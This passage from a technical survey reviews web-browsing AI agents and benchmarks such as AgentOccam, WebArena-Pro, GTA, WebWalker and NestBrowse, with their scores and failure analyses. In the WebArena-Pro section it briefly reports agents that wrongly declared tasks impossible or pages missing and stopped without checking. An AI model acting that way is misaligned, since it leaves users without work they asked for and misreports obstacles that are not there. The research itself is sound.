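AgentOccam merges such a pair into one element. It also converts tables and lists to Markdown, a plain-text format that puts each table row on one line with bars between the cells. This removes the `gridcell` or `columnheader` label from every cell.

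These two changes cut the average observation on the shop from 3,148 tokens to 1,722 and raised the overall success rate by 5.4 points, but on GitLab the success rate fell from 35.0% to 26.7%. Yang and colleagues say the simpler page sometimes led the agent to overlook an easier solution there. They give only one example, so it's hard to know whether the format caused the whole drop.

### Keeping part of an earlier page

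The agent also needs some record of pages it has left. AgentOccam asks the model to list the elements that matter on the current page each time it chooses an action. Before adding the page to the agent's history, the software discards everything except those elements, everything above and below them in the tree, and their siblings (the other elements under the same parent).

One published run asks for the email address of the dean of engineering at Stanford. This is a bridge question, because the dean's name is missing from it. The agent starts on Google's homepage, whose tree, much shortened, looks like this:

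```
RootWebArea 'Google'
    link [277] 'Gmail'
    search [6]
        combobox [12] 'Search'
        button [294] 'Search by voice'
        button [272] 'Google Search'
    contentinfo
        link [93] 'Privacy'
```

The model typed a query and named elements 12 and 272, the search box and the search button. At the next step, only this part of the fragment remained in its history:

```
RootWebArea 'Google'
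    search
        combobox 'Search'
        button 'Search by voice'
        button 'Google Search'
```

The voice button remains only because it is a sibling of the elements the model chose. The element identifiers are gone because the agent can no longer click on anything there.

BrowserAgent's memory stores conclusions in the model's own words, while AgentOccam's history keeps the page's wording, so the model can reread the evidence and perhaps notice a mistake. But the model has to decide what matters before it leaves the page, so the history, like a summary, can omit a name needed only for a later hop.

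Adding this history raised success by only 1.1 points, much less than stored conclusions did for BrowserAgent. It mainly shortened runs, from 12.0 steps to 8.6. Stop actions rose from 571 to 801, so nearly every run now ended with one. But success fell by 5.6 points on the forum and 2.1 on the shop, which Yang and colleagues attribute to dense pages and tasks that require moving through several pages.

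### Branching and pruning the plan

The last change gives the agent two planning commands. The agent uses `branch` to add a smaller goal under its current one, and `prune` to abandon a goal and return to an earlier one. The software shows it the resulting outline of goals at every step.

For example, one task asks whether the user's most recently updated GitLab issue with "feature" in its title is closed. The agent first sets a goal of reaching the issues page. It then adds a goal of searching for the keyword, sorts the results, and adds another goal of opening the latest issue. Each time the agent adds a goal, the software leaves the steps from earlier goals out of the history. Yang and colleagues compare this to a function in a computer program, which works only with its own variables.

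That could cause trouble on a multi-hop question if each hop becomes a separate goal. The page that identified the bridge entity would drop out of the history, so the agent would need to have written the entity's name in a note or in the new goal.

Planning raised the score by 4.9 points, or about 40 tasks. The two commands probably didn't produce all of that gain, because the agent used `branch` only 34 times and `prune` 47 times across the benchmark. Even if every use came in a different task, about nine tasks in ten involved neither. The planning instructions may have changed the agent's behavior in other ways, since it used the back command more than three times as often. Some of the gain may also be luck, because Yang and colleagues report that the agent's behavior varies a lot between attempts.

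### SteP, WebPilot and the graders

AgentOccam scored 43.1%, 9.8 points more than SteP, an agent with 14 strategies that people wrote for WebArena's websites. Yang and colleagues ran SteP themselves, with the same model and websites. When they added SteP's strategies to AgentOccam, its score fell to 41.1%. The strategies helped on the shopping site but misled the agent elsewhere. In one forum task, the agent had already found a suitable section but kept leaving it, because one of the strategies was to look at the full alphabetical list.

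AgentOccam's 5.9-point lead over WebPilot is less certain. WebPilot explores several possible sequences of actions and uses a different model, GPT-4o. Its developers reported the 37.2% score themselves and had not yet released their code.

Yang and colleagues also corrected some of WebArena's graders. One marked "December 15th" wrong because its reference answer was "Dec 15th", and others had incorrect reference answers. Yang and colleagues say AgentOccam still leads even if all its successes under changed graders are counted as failures, so the corrections don't explain its advantage.

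AgentOccam's advantage was smaller on live websites. It completed 54.3% of 129 tasks with fixed answers from the WebVoyager benchmark, compared with 51.9% for another agent, Agent-E. The difference was three tasks, and each agent was run once.

### How static text gets misread

The clearest published case of misread static text comes from Zhou and colleagues' GPT-4 agent. It typed "DMV area", a name for the region around Washington, D.C., into a search box with the identifier 2430. The next observation showed the same words in a StaticText node, number 5172, which meant that the box was already filled in. GPT-4 kept retyping them until it reached the step limit. The text was short, but it was on a separate line from the box it described. GPT-4 also failed to use the record of its previous action in its input, so the page format can't be the only cause.

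The same separation could produce wrong answers. In the tree of WebArena's shop, "$279.49" is a separate node, and the agent has to infer from the node's position that this is the price of the fax machine on the line above. This is easy with one product, but if a page lists twenty, some with an old price next to the sale price, an agent could plausibly match a product with the wrong price. None of these papers measures how often that happens.

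Tables can cause a similar problem when each cell has its own line. AgentOccam's Markdown version of a store dashboard includes these rows:

```
| Search Term | Results | Uses |
| hollister | 1 | 19 |
| Antonia Racer Tank | 23 | 2 |
```

The table makes clear that customers searched for "hollister" 19 times and that the search found one product. As a flat list of cells, the row becomes a word and two numbers, and the model has to count back to the headers to interpret them. If it miscounts, it could report "Antonia Racer Tank" as the more popular search, because 23 is larger than 19. The ablation indirectly supports converting tables. On the store's admin pages, success rose from 25.3% to 37.4% when the page text became simpler. But success on the map site rose almost as much, and Yang and colleagues did not test table conversion separately from merging.

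AgentOccam's merging probably doesn't rejoin sentences that links break into pieces, like the one about Edward IV. It combines a text node with a link that has the same label, but "Edward IV" appears only once in that sentence, so the pieces would stay separate. Any harm from the split is again inferred from the format, since BrowserAgent's small model read the sentence correctly.

There is better evidence that missing text lowers scores. Supplying the whole page instead of one screenful raised AgentOccam's score by 5.8 points. Some of the gain came from eliminating aimless scrolling, but the agent also had more text in which to find its answer. On a long encyclopedia article, the same approach could leave the one sentence the agent needs among thousands of irrelevant tokens. NestBrowse, a later system, instead extracts the passages relevant to a stated goal.

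An agent can also read the text correctly but misunderstand what it refers to. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the best-selling product of 2022, it answered from a list of best sellers on the store's homepage, which covered recent purchases. It needed to generate a sales report for 2022 instead. In a multi-hop question, a mistake like this at the first hop would make every later search look for the wrong thing.

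### WebArena-Pro

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted applications that imitate services such as Slack, Notion and Spotify. Ninety-six of the tasks involve more than one application. An agent can take up to 50 browser actions per task and succeeds only if it meets every criterion.

GenericAgent is most like the agents described so far. It receives the accessibility tree and chooses one action at a time, but it also gets a screenshot with numbered marks on the elements. The other agents in the table are coding assistants that control a browser through a program called Playwright. They can search the text of a page, run commands and save files.

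| Agent and model | All tasks | One application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 67.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 65.7% | 55.2% |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 52.9% | 37.5% |
| GenericAgent, Gemma4 31B | 30.3% | 38.2% | 13.5% |
| GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 32.8% | 9.4% |

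These percentages aren't comparable with AgentOccam's because the applications are different and Kerboua and colleagues discarded any candidate task that a test agent solved on its first attempt.

The coding assistants' lead comes only partly from newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.3% in GenericAgent and 48.0% in OpenCode, so the software around a model can matter a great deal, as it did for AgentOccam. Kerboua and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. One plausible factor is searching within a page, which lets the agent go to a relevant line instead of reading the whole tree. Claude Code did this 1,307 times over the benchmark and requested only 76 screenshots.

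Every agent in the table still does worse when a task involves several applications, but the stronger agents' success rates drop less. Claude Code's falls by about a sixth, while Gemma4 31B's falls by almost two thirds.

Kerboua and colleagues illustrate the failures with individual runs and don't count how often each kind occurs. Several would look familiar in a multi-hop question:

- **Wrong entity or value.** Gemini 3.1 Pro had to email a contact named Leon Green and sent the message to the wrong address. Qwen 3.6 27B had to report the price of a Spotify subscription as C$11.99 and wrote $9.99.
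- **Missed constraint.** An agent built the right kind of table of product ratings but filtered for gadgets when the task required electronics.
- **Unchecked source.** An agent answered a question about a Warhammer III video from a different Warhammer video.
- **Empty answer.** Two Gemma models opened a sales deal whose closing date and status were both visible. They then ended the run without sending the answer.
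- **Premature answer.** An agent declared a task about comments on a support ticket impossible without opening the discussion.

The last of these is the error that GPT-4 made so often in 2023, and one of the strongest agents has made it too. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 was asked to publish a page called "my summer vacation", but it concluded that no such page existed and stopped. The other coding assistants found the page and published it.

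The weaker agents ran out of steps more often. Of GenericAgent's 1,683 failed runs, 52% reached the 50-step limit, compared with 15% of the coding assistants' 633. A higher limit might help some of GenericAgent's runs succeed, but most of the coding assistants' failed runs ended before they reached the limit.

### What a text tree leaves out

A tree may include a video's address but not its content. WebArena-Pro has 43 tasks that depend on the content of audio or video. Without media tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed one of them, which Kerboua and colleagues attribute to a correct guess. With tools that transcribe speech and extract still frames, it completed 30%. The same tools raised Claude Code with Opus 5.5 from 14% to 49%. The transcripts can be added to the tree as text, but the model has to receive the frames as images.

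*BEARCUBS* (Song, Thai and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 questions about the live web, about half of which depend on images, video, sound or interaction. One asks what color circle appears on a music website when the background is pink and the user presses C. People answered 84.7% of the full set correctly. OpenAI's Operator, which worked from screenshots, answered 23.4%, the best result for any agent that could operate a browser.

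Those tests date from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current agents. Even with access to screenshots, Operator answered only 12.7% of the multimodal questions. It scored 33.9% on the text questions, while OpenAI's Deep Research, which could search and read pages but not operate a browser, scored 60.7%. These questions usually take several pages to answer, so the result suggests that searching and reading well mattered more than being able to click.

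In one case, Operator found the book named in the question, a reference work on ancient languages, but left without looking through the scanned pages and took a wrong answer from another website. It failed partly because it did not persist. Song and colleagues found that the agents often avoided interactions like looking through scanned pages.

Ai2's MolmoWeb doesn't use the tree. At each step it receives a screenshot, the page's title and address, and its recent actions, and replies with a position to click or another command. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues explain that they use screenshots because people also navigate by what they see, trees can be incomplete or misleading, and a single page's tree can take up tens of thousands of tokens.

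The eight-billion-parameter version of MolmoWeb completed 78.2% of WebVoyager tasks with up to 100 steps. An agent that used Gemini 3 Flash and read only accessibility trees completed 85.6%. It also led on three other benchmarks by 9 to 14 points. Gupta and colleagues point out that Gemini is presumably much larger, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the tree alone. But unlike the tree-reading agent, MolmoWeb must also hit the right spot on the screen and recognize the letters in the image before it can understand them.

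MolmoWeb learned largely from tree-reading agents. Gupta and colleagues had people and a tree-reading agent do the same tasks, and collected 2,700 runs from each. A model trained on the agent's runs scored 53.0% on WebVoyager, while one trained on the people's runs scored 35.4%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people explore more and take detours, while the tree's information about page structure helps the agent take a more direct route.

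Screenshots work least well for reading text, which most multi-hop questions require. MolmoWeb sometimes misreads small text and struggles with complex questions about long passages. A tree may split the sentence about Edward IV into five pieces, but it gives every letter correctly.

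## GTA: questions whose evidence lies on several linked pages

Even an agent that reads text perfectly has to find the right page. This is fairly easy on Wikipedia, because a search for a name usually brings up the article about it. It is harder on other websites. A shop has a separate page for each product, and a health site may describe a drug's dose on one page and its interactions on another. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test generated from more than 50 public sites of this kind, covering shopping, sport, finance, health and government. The test has 5,000 questions that each draw on one site and 600 that each draw on two.

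### From a crawl to a question

The software first crawls a site, following its links level by level. It builds a graph in which each page is a node and each hyperlink is an arrow from one page to another. For every page, it stores the accessibility tree and the shortest route it has found to that page.

It then picks a page, finds others with similar content, and chooses one of the close matches at random. It gives both pages to GPT-5.1, which writes a question that should require both to answer. The two pages don't have to link to each other, but both must be reachable through the site's links.

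Each question then goes through four checks:

1. A language model rejects unrelated questions joined by "and", such as one that asks for the Giants' starting pitcher and the link to a depth chart.
2. A model reads the two source pages and confirms the answer.
3. A model looks for missing context, as in "When did the team last win a championship?"
4. The software confirms that the crawled graph contains a route to the evidence.

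Huang and colleagues count hops by the pages that supply evidence. If *P*\* is the shortest route that leads to the answer, the question is multi-hop of order *n* when

|{*v* ∈ *P*\* : evidence(*v*) ≠ ∅}| ≥ *n*, with *n* > 1

Here *v* is a page on the route, and evidence(*v*) is whatever the answer needs from that page. Pages the agent only passes through don't count toward the question's order. In one sample question, the agent must find the combined price of two models of Under Armour football cleats and which model has the higher customer rating. The answer is $240 ($110 plus $130) and the Spotlight Pro, which is rated 4.7 to the other model's 4.5. An agent might go through the homepage and a category page to reach the two product pages, but the question would still be of order two.

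This is a comparison question that names its subjects, as do the paper's other two samples. If these samples are typical, GTA mostly tests whether an agent can reach two pages it already knows it needs, and seldom whether it can identify a bridge entity that the question doesn't name.

The first check uses only the question, so it can't rule out a shortcut on the site, such as a category page that might list both pairs of cleats with their prices and ratings. Still, the questions are hard to answer from a search engine alone. A model given only Google search snippets answered 14% of them correctly, compared with 95% and 100% of the information questions from AgentTrek and NNetNav, two earlier sets of generated tasks.

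Annotators rated GTA's tasks as more complex but less realistic than those in two other collections. One odd sample question asks whether Derek Hill or Caleb Ferguson has more career strikeouts in baseball. Hill is an outfielder and Ferguson is a pitcher, so the question compares how often Hill struck out with how many batters Ferguson struck out.

### Scores on one site and on two

Huang and colleagues tested AgentOccam and Browser Use in a real browser. AgentOccam simplifies pages and uses a short list of commands, while Browser Use is a popular open-source program that connects a language model to a browser. Both agents often scored below 20 to 30% on questions about a single site, although they scored as high as 82% on the older WebVoyager benchmark. People answered 85% of GTA's questions correctly.

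The reference answers aren't fully reliable. When people checked 100 of them against the source pages, they confirmed 87, so the human score of 85% may be close to the highest anyone could get. The sites also keep changing after the crawl, which can make a correct answer look wrong. If football cleats go on sale, for example, their current price will no longer match the reference answer.

GTA's low scores probably come from an old model. The paper lists GPT-4o, from 2024, for "agent exploration" and GPT-5.1 for generating the tasks. GTA's crawler doesn't need an agent, so that phrase almost certainly refers to the test runs. The scores are therefore weak evidence about what an agent with a late-2026 model could do.

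On questions that need two sites, Browser Use scored 12.5% for the Mayo Clinic and WebMD, 8.2% for the CDC and WebMD, and 4.2% for Drugs.com and CVS Health. Huang and colleagues attribute these scores to the need to combine different kinds of information and cope with two layouts and vocabularies. But Browser Use also scored only 8.2% on the CDC site alone and 6.0% on the National Institutes of Health site alone, so part of the difficulty must come from the health sites themselves. The result for Drugs.com and CVS Health is better evidence that a second site adds difficulty, because the agents did moderately well on the CVS site alone.

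### One hundred failed runs

Huang and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 failures. In 90, the agent did not reach every page it needed. In 40 it stopped early, and in 40 it relied too much on the site's search box.

These categories overlap. At least 30 of the 40 early stops must also be among the 90 runs with a missing page. A run would fall into all three categories if the agent typed a vague query into a shop's search box, found one of the two products and answered from that page alone. The percentages therefore don't measure what share of the failures each problem caused. Some categories may describe the same event, since an agent that stops early often leaves a page unvisited.

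The agent visited all the necessary pages and still got the answer wrong in at most ten of the failures, so better reading alone would have prevented few of them. Huang and colleagues often traced the missed pages to poor choices of link, such as clicking one that looked similar to the right one or going round in a loop.

The finding about search boxes is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often successful runs used them. BrowserAgent answered the question about Skin Yard and Ostava with two searches and no other navigation. A shop's search box may return much worse results than Wikipedia's, but an agent that avoids it has to navigate the menus.

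### Clicking down through a site

*WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that start on a website's homepage and can navigate only by clicking links. Its benchmark, WebWalkerQA, has 680 questions in English and Chinese about the websites of conferences, universities, organizations and games. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and people checked and rewrote them.

Some questions can be answered from a single page two to four levels down, counting the homepage as the first level. Others require two pages. One of these asks for the paper submission deadline for the industry track of ACL 2025, a conference on language technology, and for the address of the venue. Answering one half doesn't help answer the other, so GTA's first check should reject the question, even though the agent has to find both pages.

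WebWalker, the agent built for the benchmark, divides the work between two prompts. The *explorer* reads the page text and a list of links, then chooses one to follow. After each click, the *critic* reads the new page, saves anything useful, and decides whether everything saved so far is enough to answer the question. If it is, the critic writes the answer. Otherwise, the explorer continues, up to a limit of 15 clicks.

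This division gives the agent a memory, and the part that navigates no longer decides when to stop. With GPT-4o, it raised overall accuracy from 33.8% for a single agent to 37.5%. The gain was largest on easy two-page questions, from 32.5% to 47.5%. On hard two-page questions, accuracy rose only from 15.0% to 15.8%. Keeping notes seems to help an agent combine information from pages it can reach, but it doesn't help much with finding pages deep in a site.

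Wu and colleagues also gave the questions to commercial systems that search the web. Tongyi, from Alibaba, did best. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab helped create the benchmark.

| Question | WebWalker with GPT-4o | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|
| One page, easy | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| One page, medium | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| One page, hard | 30.0% | 41.7% |
| Two pages, easy | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| Two pages, medium | 34.3% | 41.4% |
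| Two pages, hard | 15.8% | 34.2% |

WebWalker gets much worse as the pages get deeper in the site, while Tongyi's accuracy changes little with depth on one-page questions and falls only modestly on two-page ones. A search engine can return a page at the fourth level without going through the first three, which could explain the difference. The systems use different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of searching, but it is a reason to doubt that agents should generally prefer links to search boxes.

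The two approaches can also complement each other. When Wu and colleagues added WebWalker's notes to a simple search system, the system's accuracy rose at every level of difficulty, and it rose most on questions that needed two pages.

Some questions require the agent to reason about what it reads after it reaches the right page. One asks how many hours a person would spend at a conference lounge if they attended all its activities from December 1 to 6. The page lists the times, but the agent has to add them up to get 66 hours. Wu and colleagues count failures of this kind separately, as reasoning errors.

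### Scoring hop by hop

A final score gives no credit to an agent that finds only one of two pages. *MMInA* (2024), an older benchmark by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, records partial progress. It has 1,050 tasks across 14 websites, and many of the tasks need images as well as text. A typical long task is to book a flight to Tokyo, then find a guide, watch videos, rent a car and reserve a hotel.

In MMInA, a hop is the part of a task that the agent completes on one website, which is a broader unit than finding one fact. The scoring software keeps a list of conditions, such as an answer the agent must give or a web address it must reach. The agent has to meet these conditions in order and passes the task only if it meets all of them.

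The share of hops passed can measure progress that the final score misses. On tasks with two to four hops, a text-only agent using Google's Gemini Pro passed 34.1% of the hops but completed only 0.8% of the tasks. When it also received image captions, it passed fewer hops (11.1%) but completed more tasks (1.5%).

This happened partly because some hops are easy to pass by accident. Zhang, Tian and colleagues found that agents with too little information tended to wander through the listed websites, which could raise their hop score without bringing them closer to finishing. Hop scores are therefore most useful when they are reported with the final score and when the agent must show that it found the right fact to pass a hop.

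### Do errors compound?

An agent that gets each hop right with probability 0.8 has about a 0.41 chance of getting all four hops right, according to the *p*ᵏ formula from the design of MuSiQue.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers the same relationship from the other direction. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the number of steps *H* that it can complete with an overall success rate of *s* is

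*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent with a *p* of 0.8 has an even chance of completing a chain of about three steps. At 0.9 the chain can be between six and seven steps long, and at 0.95 more than thirteen. A small improvement in a good agent can therefore make much longer chains possible.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, that steps don't affect each other and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The paper's experiments show that models' accuracy varies and that they may correct their errors.

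MMInA's results don't fit the formula either. If every hop had the same chance of success, the first hop should be equally easy in short and long tasks. These are the results for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images:

| Hops in the task | Passed the first hop | Passed the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.5% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 12.3% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 0% |

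GPT-4V was far worse at the first hop when more hops followed it, even though Zhang, Tian and colleagues made the first hops comparable. The formula predicts that it would pass both hops of a two-hop task 32% of the time (0.565 × 0.565), but it did so only 11% of the time. The rows for longer tasks may be based on few examples, but the gap between the first two rows is large.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues found that agents usually did well when they received each hop as a separate task. They suggest that the full task gives agents too many websites to choose from. An agent that can't operate the flight website may try the travel guide, fail to book a flight there too, and return without remembering what it had tried. With only one website available, it would keep trying until something worked.

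On WebWalkerQA, by contrast, the WebWalker agent did better than the formula predicts at every difficulty level. It answered 55% of easy one-page questions, so independent errors would give about 30% on questions that need two such pages, but it answered 47.5% of the easy two-page questions. On hard questions it answered 15.8%, compared with a prediction of 9% if both pages are at the fourth level and 15% if one is at the third. The one-page and two-page categories don't match exactly, so these comparisons are approximate. One likely reason for the better results is that some websites are easier to navigate, so an agent that finds one page there will probably find the other.

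A third test, *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), is a game in which models must get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links, with a limit of 30 steps. The models saw the titles of up to 50 links at a time, without any article text, and could not search. Gemini 3.1 succeeded in 96% of games when the shortest route had three or four links, but in 29% when it had seven or eight. If its success rate per link had stayed the same, at about 99%, it would have succeeded in around 92% of the longer games.

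Pages seven or eight links away are probably obscure ones that few other articles mention, so each choice is harder and there are more of them. Multiplying the success rate of one hop by itself shows why long chains are fragile, but not how well an agent will do on them.

### The plan or the click

An agent may miss a page because its plan was bad or because it carried out a good plan badly. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tried to separate these causes by giving agents sound plans for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest GameStop. They based the plans, which had about three steps each, on experts' notes about the pages and states that each task has to go through.

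Even with these plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. A better plan alone would not have made most of the failed runs succeed. Plans that GPT-5 nano wrote itself in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, worked almost as well as those from the experts' notes.

In one failed run, the agent had to find deals for the Great Escape, an amusement park owned by Six Flags. It planned to open the deals section, select the park and collect the deals, which seems reasonable. But it couldn't select the park from a drop-down menu. It tried three times, reopening the menu between attempts, and never got to the deals.

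Aghzal and colleagues call this stage *low-level execution*, which covers more than missed clicks. For GPT-5 nano, 34.2% of actions left the page unchanged. When the agent went directly to an address, 32.0% of the addresses did not lead to a working page. It also confused similar options. For example, it clicked a "Safety" button that led to a company's safety practices instead of filtering jobs by the safety department.

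The way the agent specifies its target also affects how often its actions are invalid. With GPT-5 nano, 34% of actions were invalid when it had to describe the element it wanted, compared with only 2% when it could pick an action from a numbered list. Numbering therefore prevents most clicks on elements that don't exist, but it doesn't help the agent choose which of several real links leads to the page it needs.

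For multi-hop questions, choosing the right link is probably harder than clicking it. In the WikiRace game, models reply only with a link's number, so they can't misclick, but they still lose most of the hard games. Choosing between links also requires some planning, because the agent has to guess what is behind each one. A plan with a step like "open the product page" doesn't specify which link to choose.

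These results come from small, inexpensive models, and most of the tasks are errands rather than multi-hop questions. GPT-5 nano also judged whether the runs had succeeded, and the researchers agreed with it on 43 of 50 final verdicts. A fixed plan may be even less helpful for a bridge question, whose second step depends on the first.

Aghzal and colleagues also let agents revise their plans once after a failure. This helped Gemini 2.5 Flash little, but GPT-5 nano completed substantially more tasks, probably because it could base the second plan on information about the site from the first attempt.

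### Going back after a wrong turn

Revising a plan helps only if the agent then does something different. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 WikiRace games by Gemini 3 and 18 by Claude Opus 4.5. Both models usually started sensibly, moving from a narrow topic to a broad one with many links. But about two thirds of Gemini's games and three fifths of Claude's contained loops. In nearly all of these, the model noted in its reasoning that it had returned to the same page, but it often kept alternating between neighbouring pages until it ran out of steps.

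On the hardest routes, Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of games and won 10% of those. It won all the games in which it didn't revisit a page. These loops may not have caused the losses, because a model that is already off track has more time to revisit pages. Any return to an earlier page also counts as a loop, even if the model goes back deliberately to try another link.

Going back deliberately can help. The usual back command returns only one page, but a wrong turn may have happened several pages earlier. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, describe an agent that can return to any earlier page at once. After each action, it does the following:

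1. A critic prompt compares the page before the action with the page after it, records useful details and decides whether to continue or go back.
2. If the decision is to go back, another prompt reads the list of earlier steps and chooses one. It also writes down what the agent learned from the failed route.
3. The software loads the web address saved at that step and removes the later steps from the agent's history. The lesson stays.

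Keeping the lesson is important, because otherwise the agent could return to the same page and make the same choice again.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues compared this method, called *rollback*, with two others. A one-way agent could only use the ordinary back command. A best-first agent scored every page and moved to the one with the highest score. The first two rows show the share of WebVoyager tasks completed, and the third is based on a random set of 100 tasks.

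| Model | One-way | Best-first | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

The agents received accessibility trees and could take up to 16 steps. Rollback performed best with all three models, although its lead with Qwen was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In a separate test, the methods did about equally well with eight steps, and the two that could switch pages gained more from extra steps. After going back, an agent needs enough steps left to try another route.

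The best-first method can go wrong on multi-hop questions because a page that leads to the answer may contain no sign of it and so get a low score. This is often true of the page that identifies a bridge entity, and an agent that always moves to the most promising page might leave before searching for that entity's name. The rollback agent's critic has instructions to judge whether a step helps, even if the answer isn't there yet, and to go back only when it is sure that the page is a dead end. With Llama on WebVoyager, the rollback agent changed course 3.2 times per task, compared with 5.3 for the best-first agent.

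Loading an old address doesn't undo a submitted form or a change to an account. It may also lose filters if the site doesn't store them in the address. *WebOperator* (2025) first tries to return to the earlier page in a second browser tab, so a failed attempt doesn't affect the original page. These problems matter less when the agent is only answering questions, because looking up prices or birthdays usually changes nothing on the site.

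Rollback also depends on the critic detecting the mistake. An error message or an unchanged page is easy to recognize, but the product page for the wrong pair of cleats shows a price and a rating, just as the right page does, so the critic may miss the mistake.

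## NestBrowse: extracting the relevant text from long pages

An agent has to read a page to tell whether it is the right one, but some pages are too long for a model to read at once. Many models can take in 128,000 or 256,000 tokens at a time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* that a single web page can easily exceed 64,000 tokens and may even exceed a million.

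Shorter pages add up too. Li and colleagues tracked how much text their agent processed on questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts. After about 20 tool calls, the total had passed 128,000 tokens, and about 85% of the tasks were still unfinished. An agent that kept every page in its input would have run out of room by then.

BrowserAgent saves room by discarding old pages and keeping notes. It can scroll through a long article, but each scroll uses up a step. Other agents cut off the end of a long page, which may contain the answer. Li and colleagues' agent, *NestBrowse*, reads each page in segments and keeps only the text relevant to a stated goal.

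### Four tools

NestBrowse works in a real browser but receives only text. It has four tools:

- **Search** sends one or more queries to Google and returns the top ten results for each.
- **Visit** opens a web address and returns the text relevant to a goal.
- **Click** operates a link or button. If this opens a new page, the tool returns the text relevant to a goal.
- **Fill** types into a form field.

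Search and visit are enough for what Li and colleagues call *static information*, which is there as soon as the page loads. *Dynamic information* appears only after the page's scripts have run or a user has interacted with the page, for example by pressing a button or submitting a form. It may have no URL for a fetch tool to open.

Li and colleagues left scrolling and in-page search out of NestBrowse. In their view, both only limit how much of a page the agent receives at a time, which is pointless if the software reads the whole page anyway. This makes sense for text that has already loaded, but NestBrowse, like AgentOccam, can miss products that a shop loads only as the user scrolls.

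### The inner loop

NestBrowse has an *outer loop*, in which the model reasons, chooses a tool and receives the result, much like the agents described so far. The model keeps all of these results in its input, which is practical because they are short.

When a visit or a click opens a new page, an *inner loop* starts. The outer loop supplies a goal *g*, and the software splits the page into segments *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. The model reads them in order and collects useful text in a workspace *W*, which starts out empty. For each segment *P*ᵢ, the update is

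*W* ← *W* ∪ *f*(*P*ᵢ, *g*)

where *f*(*P*ᵢ, *g*) is the text in the segment that is relevant to the goal. After the last segment, the outer loop receives *W* in place of the page.

Suppose the question is when the father of the Princes in the Tower was born. The agent opens the article about the princes with the goal of finding out who their father was, and the software splits it into three segments:

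1. The introduction states that the brothers were the only sons of King Edward IV and Elizabeth Woodville. *W* now contains that sentence.
2. The next segment describes their disappearance in 1483 and doesn't mention their father. *W* stays the same.
3. The last segment covers theories about their fate. *W* stays the same.

The outer loop receives one sentence instead of an article. It can then open the page about Edward IV with the new goal of finding his date of birth.

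In practice, the model writes down where the relevant material is in each segment, copies out the original passage as fully as possible, and adds a short summary. From the second segment onwards, it also receives the passages and summary so far and merges them with whatever is new. Because the model rewrites its notes at every segment, it can lose material that the union in the formula would keep, and this risk is greater on longer pages.

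The inner loop also has to keep the element identifiers that the outer loop may need. If it returned the sentence about Edward IV without the link's number, the agent would have the name but couldn't click the link.

This design shortens the outer loop's input, but the model still reads every segment of every page it opens.

### Training one model for both loops

Li and colleagues trained the same model to run both loops. They collected example runs and discarded any with a badly formatted response, an invalid tool call or a wrong final answer. The model then learned to imitate the remaining runs. The quantity that training minimizes is

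*L* = λ_out *L*_out + λ_in *L*_in

Here *L*_out measures how poorly the model predicts the outer loop's reasoning and tool calls, and *L*_in does the same for the text the inner loop extracts. Li and colleagues gave both a weight of 1.

The two NestBrowse agents were trained on questions from SailorFog-QA-V2, a synthetic collection, because they are harder than questions like HotpotQA's, which often take only one or a few searches to answer. One agent is based on a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters and the other on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion. Each can read 128,000 tokens and make up to 100 tool calls.

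### Fewer tools and less text

To test the design separately from the training, Li and colleagues ran four versions of the agent on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They tested the versions on the 103 text-only questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and on XBench, a set of Chinese search questions.

| Version | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard browser tools, whole pages | 46.6% | 40.0% |
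| Four tools, whole pages | 55.3% | 40.0% |
| Standard browser tools, extracted text | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Four tools, extracted text | 73.8% | 71.0% |

Extraction helped more than simplifying the tools, and the two changes together helped more than the sum of their separate gains. On GAIA, simpler tools added 8.7 points and extraction added 13.6, for a sum of 22.3, but the two together added 27.2. On XBench, simpler tools added nothing by themselves but added ten points once the agent was also extracting text. One plausible reason is that choosing better actions doesn't help much when a few long pages fill the model's input. The extra gain from combining them on GAIA is only five questions, though, so some of it could be luck.

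Another test varied who does the reading. Li and colleagues kept their 30-billion-parameter agent in the outer loop and tried three models in the inner loop, on 100 BrowseComp questions:

| Inner-loop model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| NestBrowse, 4 billion parameters | 24 |
| NestBrowse, 30 billion parameters | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 |

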